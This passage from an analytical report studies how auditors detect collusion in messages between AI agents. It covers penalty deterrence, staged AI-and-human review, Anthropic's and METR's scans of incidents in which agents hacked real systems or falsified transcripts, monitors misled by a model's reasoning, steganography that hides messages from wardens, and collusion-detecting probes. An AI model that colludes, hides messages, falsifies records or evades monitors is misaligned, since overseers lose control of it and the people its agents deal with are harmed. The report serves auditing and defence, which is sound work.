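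Aumann and Lindell considered requiring a fixed overall probability of catching a dishonest party, but found that no protocol could meet this requirement, because a party that cheats in only one run out of a hundred can't be caught in more than 1% of runs. They therefore defined the probability over only the runs in which the party cheats. The detection probabilities for agent messages should be read the same way. The 0.8% figure applies to a violating message that an agent has sent, and doesn't measure how often agents send such messages.

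In a covert-security protocol, an honest party can never be accused, because cheating leaves evidence that a computer can check. Only part of a message audit works this way. If a company opens a message that doesn't match its commitment, the auditor's software always detects the mismatch. For a single altered message, ε therefore equals the sampling rate of 1%, and the loss has to exceed 100 times the gain to deter cheating. Deciding whether a matching message amounts to price fixing requires judgement, and a reviewer can miss a real case or accuse an honest company.

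### Losses for operators and for agents

An operator can lose money, customers or a licence, and can respond by changing its agents' instructions, replacing the model or closing a channel. The deterrence condition applies to it as to any company, but it can't lose more than it has. If an operator's entire assets are worth 50 times the gain from a violation, it can't pay a fine of 125 times the gain, so the auditor has to raise the sampling rate instead.

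In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that penalties for the owners of AI agents will not be enough. An owner may be bankrupt or out of the courts' reach. Even a careful owner often doesn't know what its agents are trying to achieve, and supervising every decision would cost more than delegating saves. They compare the agent to a shop employee who commits a crime for private reasons, and say the law needs to be able to punish the employee as well as the employer.

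Under one proposal, an AI agent suffers a loss when anything gets in the way of its goals, such as losing money, computing power or permissions. This doesn't require the agent to be conscious. The proposal would also have agents run legal entities with assets that a court can seize. Without something like this, an agent that owns nothing and keeps no memory after its task has little to lose from an audit a month later.

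Even a certain and immediate penalty may not deter an agent. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents that could punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. All the agents ran on the same Grok model. In the first condition, nobody enforced the rules. In the second, a victim's or witness's report led to a penalty about as often as such crimes lead to legal action in New South Wales. In the third, a signed record proved every valid report, and the agents knew this from their prompt. Over five runs of each condition, the agents committed 191, 267 and 260 crimes, respectively.

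One agent, called Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a drawback. The other nine agents committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with uncertain proof and 9 with certain proof. In a later study by the same researchers, one agent received 54 of the 57 penalties, and the median time from a penalty to that agent's next crime was one simulated hour. When the software instead refused the forbidden actions, the agents committed no crimes.

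The results suggest that penalties may discourage agents with no particular reason to break the rules, but not an agent whose instructions favour breaking them. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested one model and had designed the record system themselves, and because agents in the second study reported few of the crimes. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found no benefit from punishment among language models. In an experiment where players contribute to a common fund, being able to punish one another led people to give about 12 tokens more in the final round, while language models of every size tested gave slightly less than they did without punishment.

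Other models do respond to penalties, sometimes by breaking a rule they would otherwise have followed. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants, each working alone rather than exchanging messages with other agents. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated only the requirement, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but the changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 are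 large.

The stated fine equaled the saving, so breaking the rule paid off on average unless an audit was certain. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the rule when it didn't know the odds of an audit, but once it knew them, it behaved as the deterrence condition predicts. This complicates Avenhaus's case for announcing the inspection rate. An announcement helps if the detection probability times the loss exceeds the gain, but otherwise it may persuade an obedient agent that violations are worthwhile.

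Telling models about actual penalties increased compliance more. When Okamoto and colleagues told models facing a weak audit that a similar company had been fined, compliance rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. Publicising confirmed findings might therefore deter some agents more than publishing the sampling rate.

Operators and developers can also use audit findings to train a model. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean a reward or penalty that makes a behaviour more or less likely, whether or not the model thinks about it. The model may, however, learn to avoid detection instead of violations. *Deviant Machines* (2026) warns that this may happen if a training penalty is the only sanction, unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from those they monitor. The OpenAI agents that altered their transcripts when they expected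 a check had a similar motive.

### Copies of one model

An operator may run a thousand copies of one model, and it is unclear whether they count as one party or a thousand. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's acts does not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both, or one will take the blame while the other carries on. A penalty therefore has to reach all the copies that share a goal.

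Suppose each of the thousand copies sends one violating message a day. The auditor has only a 0.8% chance of catching any particular copy, but a 99.97% chance of catching at least one. If the operator then withdraws the model, one finding stops all thousand copies. If the copies also share the same goal and all make the same choice, the only options are a thousand violations or none. To deter the model, the total loss then has to be only slightly greater than the total gain, instead of 125 times as large.

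The calculation reverses if each copy decides for itself and cares only about its own task. When the other 999 are already breaking the rule, the shared penalty is almost certain whether or not the last copy joins them, so collective punishment gives that copy hardly any reason to comply.

Real copies seem to fall between these cases. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which agents built on the same model made correlated choices, so one bad decision tended to recur across many agents. But *Deviant Machines* describes a message board on which some agents that recognised a rule broke it, while others declined to break it. Agents also influence one another. In a randomised experiment with seven models, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found that one agent's admission of cheating could raise cheating among its teammates, and that one honest agent could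 lower it. The messages had no effect on agents that had already decided.

The formula for *k* messages can still hold despite this clustering, because it requires only that the messages escape detection independently, not that the agents decide independently. But copies that choose the same violation may also choose the same wording. The reviewer then tends to recognise all of their messages or none, as with the code word, so the 99.97% overstates the protection that a thousand copies give the auditor.

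Correlation between copies of a model makes each confirmed finding more useful, since the auditor can search the other copies' messages for the same behaviour. It also makes mistakes more harmful. At a false positive rate of 1%, a daily sample of 10,000 messages produces about 100 false flags. If a single flag were enough to suspend every copy, an honest operator would lose all its agents every day, so the auditor has to confirm a violation before anyone acts against the model.

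## Reviewing the selected messages

Auditors can save effort by reviewing the selected messages in stages. A filter that takes little compute, such as a keyword search or a small AI model, checks every message and passes on the suspicious ones. A stronger AI model reads those more carefully, and people read only what it flags.

### A worked example of staged review

Suppose the auditor in the running example reviews the whole day's record of 1,000,000 messages, 100 of which are violating. The filter passes on 98% of the violating messages and 5% of the innocent ones. The AI reviewer flags 90% of the violating messages it receives and 1% of the innocent ones. Human reviewers then recognise 90% of the violating messages that reach them and mistake 2% of the innocent ones for violations.

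| Stage | Violating messages left | Innocent messages left | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the filter | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| After the AI reviewer | 88 | 500 | 15% |
| After people | 79 | 10 | 89% |

Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage, 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.79. This is close to the 0.8 assumed in the previous section. Later stages cannot recover a message that the filter dropped, so the filter should forward any doubtful message.

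Most flags are false until people have checked them, because innocent messages outnumber violations by 10,000 to one. If *v* is the share of messages that break the rule and *f* is the share of innocent messages that a review flags, the share of flags that are genuine is

rv / (rv + f(1 − v))

With a recall of 0.8, half of the flags are genuine only if *f* is about 0.008%, or one innocent message in 12,500. The three stages together bring *f* down to 0.001%. Real reviewers would probably do worse than those in the example, because the innocent messages that reach the later stages already look suspicious.

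People's time is the scarcest resource. A person needs about an hour to read the whole 40-message conversation around each flag, so the 588 flags from the AI reviewer would take 74 eight-hour shifts. If the auditor reviews only the sample of 10,000 messages, the AI reviewer produces about six flags a day, which one person can handle.

Anthropic reviews its own agents' recorded work in a similar way. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document, two AI monitors read the traffic at different sampling rates. They check every response written with extended reasoning in common agent software, and 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents. They check only 0.2% of other tool-use traffic and 0.02% of the rest. A second stage removes false positives, leaving about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read.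 The blog also reports that the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### Anthropic's retrospective scans

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its old records for similar events. These were transcripts of single agents, mostly Claude models attempting hacking exercises, not messages between agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real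 organisations. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The reviewers identified all three incidents within a day of starting, although the earliest dated from April. The evidence had been on file for about three months, but nobody had looked for it until another company's disclosure prompted them to. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

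The first scan also missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Its staff came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, tried and failed to abort it, and then broke into a third party's system. A more accurate reviewer would also have missed this incident if it had received the same incomplete set of transcripts.

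Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

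This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but weaker evidence about other misconduct. The first stage would have dropped a transcript in which an agent deceived its operator without any sign of internet access. Finding the four known incidents again is also a weak test of recall, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan, and a scan with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four 5% of the time.

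Each incident involved one Claude instance working alone, so a reviewer could find all the evidence in one transcript. A price agreement between two companies' agents might leave half the evidence in each company's transcripts, and a scan that checked each transcript separately could flag neither.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the OpenAI message board is closer to an audit of messages between agents. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The team used roughly $400,000 in API credits supplied by OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI eventually let the team process 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, an AI reviewer could read a day's traffic in the running example in 75 seconds.

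METR also worked in stages. The copy of the storage area that the agents had used as a board contained about 20 million entries. The agents began their messages with "zz", and a search for those letters reduced the total to 1.2 million, most of them fragments of files that software had to reassemble. The team examined the 18.8 million discarded entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like intentional communication. Auditors who use a simple filter should always check the discarded entries, because otherwise they cannot know what the filter has missed.

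The investigators did not have time to read the transcripts themselves, so they gave most of the work to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These reviewers made twelve sweeps through the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, such as deleting messages or deceiving people. One sweep, for agents that considered alerting a human, produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real. An early sweep for deception missed all the falsified transcripts. A later sweep for tampering caught many of them but missed the tampering by the agent that had founded the board.

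The AI reviewers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could absorb. The investigators had no time to read much of the final results for three of the twelve sweeps. One reviewer left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

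### Errors that AI reviewers make

An auditor can make an AI reviewer stricter, but it will then usually raise more false alarms. Across the AI monitors tested in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Requiring a monitor to give evidence sharply increased false alarms where the text contained explicit, easily quoted passages about misbehaviour. It helped little with flattery and bias, which the monitors often missed because the signs were spread across the conversation. Agents that arrange prices through hints over many messages would probably be hard to detect for the same reason.

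Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the violations in real traffic. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, reports that OpenAI says it cannot confidently quantify how many violations its monitor misses, and that it plans tests in which an agent deliberately tries to get sabotage past the monitor. An auditor of messages could similarly add invented violations to the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer recognises 40 out of 50, its recall on such messages is 0.8, with a margin of error of about 0.11. Recall on real messages may be lower, since colluding agents may hide their meaning better than the auditor's examples do.

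Auditors should be cautious about numbers from a single AI reviewer for the same reason. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders in its study of the four incidents, and its staff could not check all of their verdicts by hand. It is more confident in comparisons that use the same grader under different conditions than in absolute rates. Likewise, an auditor can trust a sudden doubling of flags from one reviewer more than an estimate that 220 messages broke the rules.

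### Reviewers from the same model family

GPT-5.6 Sol, which reviewed the transcripts for METR, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then used a second AI reviewer, which suggested that the first reviewer may have overstated the problem because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

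METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The concern is reasonable, since Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated cases in which frontier models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. METR's evidence does not show that using the same model as agent and reviewer caused the lenient reviews, because it did not have another developer's model review the same transcripts.

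*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether a model rates an action more favourably when the action appears to be its own. The paper's hypothesis is that the layout of the conversation matters most. For example, a model may judge code more leniently when the code appears in its own previous turn. If the bias arises only when a model judges work it produced itself, tests on a fixed set of stored examples will overstate how good a monitor it is.

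Anthropic's study of one of its hacking incidents is consistent with this, and shows that a fresh copy of the same model can recognise evidence that the original explained away. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. It clearly recognised new evidence as coming from the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the history, they judged 79% of it to be real.

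The reviewer should at least work in a new conversation, with the messages presented as somebody else's. Using a model from another developer adds protection, though it may miss some of the same problems because its training was similar. In the running example, the auditor could have two unrelated models read the sample, then send people every message on which the models disagree. People should also read a small random share of the messages that both models cleared, because the models won't disagree when they make the same error.

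### The context a message needs

One of the first messages on the OpenAI board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for help because the software flaw it had to exploit produced output that no other part of the program used. A reader could hardly work this out from the message alone. Until their third visit, even METR's investigators believed "PHASEONE" was a project stage rather than part of an agent's name.

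METR had AI reviewers pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read, summarise what the agent was doing at the time, and match writers with readers. The database covered about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, though some were duplicates or failed attempts to post. The added context made it possible to sort messages by project, but the AI classifier still confused attempts to falsify transcripts with attempts to trick the scorer, so METR merged the two categories.

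An auditor with only a gateway's record has no transcripts. The reviewer then needs at least the rest of the conversation, the identities of the sender and recipient, and the business records that show whether a statement is true. The companies could commit to those records along with the messages, so they cannot invent an explanation after the draw.

More context can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic ran its offline monitor, which reads recorded work, on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. If an auditor had sampled 0.2% of the 1,881 actions in that run, and the monitor had judged each sampled action independently, the chance of at least one flag would have been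 about 4% with the reasoning and 85% without it.

Removing the reasoning does not always help. In another incident, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning, and flagged nothing when that reasoning was removed. An auditor can review the material with and without the reasoning and keep all flags from both reviews, but this also adds false positives. Messages between agents may also contain persuasive explanations, such as "our lawyers have approved this exchange of prices". The reviewer should treat these as claims to check.

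### What a delayed reviewer gains

A delayed reviewer can spend more computation on each message because no agent is waiting for an answer. METR's twelve sweeps through the same transcripts are an extreme case. In the running example, an AI reviewer could spend an hour on each of the day's six flags, check the prices mentioned against both companies' invoices, and write a report for the person who makes the final decision.

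The delayed reviewer can also see what happened after a message was sent. A message about "the usual level from Monday" is much easier to interpret when the reviewer knows that both companies raised prices on Monday. Anthropic makes a similar argument for keeping data from customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days. According to rud.is, the company has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the accounts' owners, and caught several of these attackers only by looking across many requests over time.

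An auditor may learn what to look for long after the conversation has ended. Anthropic learned what to search for from OpenAI's disclosure, and an auditor investigating a price agreement could learn it from a customer's complaint or a former employee. If somebody explains the agents' code word, for example, the auditor can search the old record again.

Repeat searches can also compensate for a control that failed at the time. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were switched off for about 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors who rated or wrote responses. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts it had kept. According to rud.is, Sonnet 5 flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate safety tests, and the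 company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The search could not undo any harm, but it gave Anthropic evidence about a period for which it otherwise had none. Anthropic still thought that other, similar problems had become more likely, according to a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

People may also interpret the same evidence differently on a second reading. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, mainly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later edited the transcripts, reran the models from the edited points, and concluded that Claude had been biased in interpreting the evidence and reckless in pursuing its task. METR's account changed too. On its second visit, it had about 285 transcripts, covering only about 30% of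 the relevant activity. It discovered the falsified transcripts on its third visit, when it had nearly all of the transcripts.

These gains all depend on keeping the messages. Anthropic found the January incident more than six months later, so a rule that deleted transcripts after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. In a commit-then-reveal scheme, the companies have to keep the texts and the salts for as long as the auditor may want to check more messages. The auditor could then combine an old root with a new public random value and draw another 10,000 messages from the same day. Each new draw would expose more of the companies' business, so their contract should limit how often the auditor can draw and for how long.

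## Hidden messages in readable text

An auditor with a complete log can sample a message that contains a violation and still miss the violation, because the message may look harmless. Steganography hides a message inside another that looks ordinary, so that readers don't notice it. In the running example, one company's agent could use the wording of a polite note about delivery times to tell the other company's agent what price to charge. A reviewer would catch almost none of these messages.

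### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the problem as a story about two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through a warden, who reads everything and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a code or anything encrypted. Encryption alone cannot help them, because it hides a message's content but not the fact that something is hidden. Alice therefore has to write letters that look like those of a prisoner who isn't planning an escape.

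An auditor of agent messages is in the warden's position. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Let C(x) be the probability that Alice sends the text *x* when she is hiding nothing, and S(x) the probability that she sends it when she is hiding a message. Cachin measures the distance between the two distributions by their relative entropy,

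D = Σ C(x) × log₂(C(x) / S(x))

with the sum running over every possible text. If the distributions are identical, D is zero and the scheme is perfectly secure, because reading a letter gives the warden no information about whether it hides another. If D is small, the warden has a little information. Cachin proved that a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^−D. For a distance of 0.01 bits, that is 99.3%. The limit applies to every way of examining the text, whether by a person, a statistical test or an AI model.

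Cachin's definition depends on knowing what ordinary messages look like. A one-time pad, a form of encryption whose output is completely random, is perfectly secure by this definition if the prisoners normally send each other random characters, but he points out that no warden would allow such messages. An auditor likewise needs to know how a particular agent normally writes about deliveries. With a poor estimate, the auditor is more likely to miss hidden messages and misjudge innocent ones.

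### Why a reader without the key cannot tell

In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proved that secure steganography is possible if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and most modern cryptography already relies on them. The proof makes three other assumptions:

- The sender and recipient share a secret key.
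- The sender can draw random samples of what it might ordinarily say next.
- Ordinary messages leave the sender some choice, so that nobody can fully predict them.

The sender hides a message by choosing among many natural texts, and the key determines what each choice means. To a reader without the key, the choices look as random as those in any other text. The proof shows that anyone with an efficient test for hidden messages could use it to break the scheme's keyed function, which the assumption about one-way functions rules out. The result holds even if the warden knows the method, knows how likely each ordinary text is, and picks the message the sender must hide.

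Delay does not change the result if the key is long enough, because even a month of computing time is far too little. Delay does help if the key is found later. A former employee might reveal it, or the harness's transcript might contain it, since a language model that applies a key itself needs the key in its input. The auditor could then decode every message still on file.

In the longer 2009 journal version, Hopper and colleagues warn that their proofs hold only if the sampling is perfect. A human writer probably can't produce independent samples of what they might have said, and a real warden could exploit the difference. Language models fit the assumption much better because they generate text by sampling each token from a probability distribution.

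In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) used this property to reduce Cachin's distance to exactly zero, so even unlimited computing power does not help the warden. They proved that a method is perfectly secure only if it pairs encrypted messages with ordinary texts without changing the probability of any text, and they showed which of these pairings hides the most information. In tests with the language model GPT-2, a speech model and an image model, the measured distance was about the size of the computer's rounding errors, and it was many orders of magnitude larger for three earlier methods.

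The method requires the recipient to reproduce the sender's probabilities exactly, using the same model and the same preceding text. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the method sometimes decodes bits wrongly and takes too much computation to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary.

An ordinary agent can't apply such a method just by writing, because the software around the model draws the tokens. An operator that wants to collude controls that software and can apply the method, and an agent that can run code may be able to as well. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rippin and others in which language models implemented secure steganography with a coding environment and shared resources. An auditor who can rerun the model and compare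 its token choices can catch messages hidden this way, but not those hidden in the agent's instructions or in what it decides to write about.

### How much a message can hide

A sender can hide information only where it has a choice of what to write. Entropy measures this choice in bits. Fully predictable text has zero entropy and can hide nothing, while a choice between two equally likely words has one bit. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proved that a perfectly secure scheme can hide nearly as many bits as the entropy of the ordinary text, at least when each symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones.

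Entropy varies greatly with the type of message. The speech model that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested had 0.35 bits per token, compared with 5.32 bits for a channel of random values. Suppose that agents' free text has one usable bit per token. A 500-token message can then hide 500 bits, or about 62 bytes, which is enough for "Hold at $94 until March, then raise to $97. Reply by Tuesday." The day's million messages could hide 62 megabytes.

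A fixed form leaves the sender much less choice. Suppose the companies' agents may send only a product (20 permitted values), a quantity (100) and a delivery day (5). There are then 10,000 possible messages, so each can hide at most 13.3 bits. If the product and quantity have to match a real order, only the day is free, and it can hide 2.3 bits. The table shows what this means for two kinds of secret.

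| | Free text | Form, all values free | Form, only the day free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bits per message | 500 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Messages needed to name one of 1,024 prices | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Time needed to leak a 10-megabyte customer file, using all the traffic | Under 4 hours | 6 days | 34 days |

A form is therefore a good defence against bulk leaks but a poor one against a price agreement, which needs very little information. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* that bidders rigging an auction need only one to three hidden bits per round, for example to name the company that should win.

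### What language models have managed

In early work from 2024, Motwani and others showed that leading models could encode hidden information in natural-sounding text. That year, Mathew and others found that simple forms of steganography can emerge during training if the rewards are badly chosen, even without any instruction to hide messages. Rose and colleagues, who summarise both results, add that paraphrasing the messages was not always enough to prevent the steganography.

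The most detailed recent measurements are of models that researchers prompted to hide messages but did not train to do so. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models an ordinary task, such as writing travel advice, a private message and a rule for encoding it. Each model wrote 400 texts under each of six rules, making 7,200 texts across the three models. The models then tried to recover the messages, and the researchers separately used ordinary software to check whether the texts contained them.

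| Model | Correct texts under a rule that fixes the message's position (of 400) | Correct texts under a harder rule of this kind (of 400) | Messages recovered from the same 158 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 374 | 338 | 157 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 262 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 210 | 17 | 19 |

The comparison in the last column favours Gemini, which had written 153 of the 158 texts, but the models still clearly differ in ability. All three belong to their developers' smaller, cheaper lines, so the strongest current models may do better. GPT-5.4-mini failed the harder rule mainly because 337 of its texts were too short to hold the message.

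In 706 texts, the software could reconstruct the message from a pattern that the instructions had not spelled out. Gemini wrote 675 of these. When Tailor and colleagues paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages as a control, the same procedures produced no matches, so the original matches are unlikely to be due to chance. Under one rule, Gemini recovered its own message from 331 of 400 texts, although the software had at first found no encoding in any of them. An auditor who has seized the agents' instructions may therefore still look for the wrong pattern.

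Auditors recover many more messages when they know the pattern. On 72 of Gemini's texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 5 messages when it had only the original rule and 57 after the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30. As with a code word, an auditor who learns the pattern from one confirmed case can search the archive again.

A recipient can recover a hidden message without reading the text correctly. Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, and Gemini still returned the original message in 44 cases and the changed one in only 4. It may have been guessing a likely word. Agents that guess this way would be unreliable at passing on an exact price. The experiment also measured whether messages got through, and a high success rate doesn't show that a suspicious reader would miss them.

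The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* reports that an audit using the Colosseum framework found most models, without special training, susceptible to collusion when they had a secret channel. This result concerns their willingness to collude and doesn't show how well they can hide messages in text that an auditor reads.

### Tests that pool many messages

Most practical schemes are imperfect and leave a faint trace in each message. For example, an agent may use some words slightly more often than usual. No single message looks suspicious, but a statistical test on thousands of them may reveal the difference. If the messages are independent, their distances add, so Cachin's limit for a warden who never accuses the innocent becomes 2^−nD for *n* messages.

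Suppose one pair of agents exchanges 1,000 messages a day, all with hidden content, at a distance of 0.01 bits each.

| Messages tested | Total distance | Lowest possible chance of missing the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1 bits | 93% |

A 1% sample contains about ten of the pair's messages, which makes the test almost useless. Sampling makes hidden messages harder to detect to a greater degree than it does open violations. If an agent openly proposes a price, one selected message is enough to prove it, but evidence of hidden messages comes only from examining many messages. An auditor who samples 1% of the traffic needs about 100 days to collect as many messages as a full review collects in one day.

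Ghanem derives a similar ceiling for tests that allow some false alarms. If α is the false alarm rate and D is now the total distance in nats (units of about 1.44 bits), the chance of detection is at most

α + √(D/2)

An auditor who sees only a fraction ρ of the messages can detect hidden content with probability at most α + √(ρD/2), where α is the false alarm rate and D is the total distance in nats. If D is 0.5 and α is 1%, the probability of detection is at most 51% for a full review and 6% for a 1% sample. The formula for samples assumes that the messages are independent once the hidden content is fixed.

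The paper also proposes a detector that combines several signals, such as whether an agent's wording predicts the outcome of an auction, when the agent sends messages, and the order in which it uses its tools. Ghanem states that the numbers in the paper's result tables are placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

An auditor who can read only a fixed number of messages should concentrate on a few pairs of agents. If the running example has 1,000 pairs, an auditor reading 10,000 messages could read ten from every pair or all 1,000 from each of ten pairs. The first plan has almost no power on any given day. The second allows a strong test, but has only a 1% chance of including the guilty pair. Running the test by computer on the whole log avoids this choice, but gives a machine access to all the text. It also raises more false alarms, because a test with a 1%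 false alarm rate would flag about ten innocent pairs out of 1,000 each day.

Agents can weaken these tests by spreading a hidden message over several sessions. Ghanem warns that a test that restarts with every session never accumulates enough evidence, and suggests linking sessions by a lasting identity for each agent. A delayed auditor can do this because the archive holds all the sessions. The idea needs testing, but Chu (2026) found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers up to April 2026.

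More data does not help against a perfectly secure scheme, because its distance is zero for each message and therefore for any number of messages.

### Evidence from what agents do

Hidden messages have an effect only if the agents that receive them act on them, so *Colosseum* (2026) examines conversations and actions together. It gives a group of agents a shared task for which the researchers can calculate the best possible result, then measures how far the group falls short of it, which is called regret. If some agents pursue a goal of their own, the regret shows the damage even when the conversation looks normal.

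An auditor in the running example could compare the companies' prices with an estimate of what competition would produce. This is harder than in a designed task, because nobody knows the correct price, and costs and demand change. High prices also don't prove that anyone sent a message, since they can result from tacit collusion. But unlike text analysis, this approach can work even when the companies make their messages look innocent, because they can't profit from a price agreement without changing prices.

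### Probes that read a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Even if an agent's words look innocent, its activations may show that it is colluding. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then tested the probes on a blackjack game in which players counted cards and signalled to each other through public behaviour.

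Their results use AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random guilty case higher than a random innocent one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On each of four models, the best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in the blackjack game. Claude models that read the transcripts could not separate guilty games from innocent ones unless they first saw examples. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 guilty games.

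The probes transferred only partly to tasks in which agents had begun to collude without being told to, which is where auditors most need help. In one such task, the agents openly mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

One explanation, from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), is that probes in the earlier tests could score well by recognising the instruction to collude, which every colluding agent had received and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, about the same as guessing. Another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe scored 1.00, but dropped to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the agents' input.

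Probes also detected some signal of the decision itself. When agents with identical instructions could choose whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 without the instruction. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 45% of attempts before the committee voted. This is weak for an alarm but much better than reading the conversation, since the best reader of public positions caught only 5% of attempts at the same false alarm rate. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Probes also scored 0.995 on agents that had acquired the goal through training, with no instruction in their input.

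Agents may be able to adapt to probes. In a study by Das and others that both papers cite, warning colluders about a probe barely changed its AUROC, but the probe caught fewer of them at a fixed threshold. An operator that never rechecks the threshold could miss this drop in detection.

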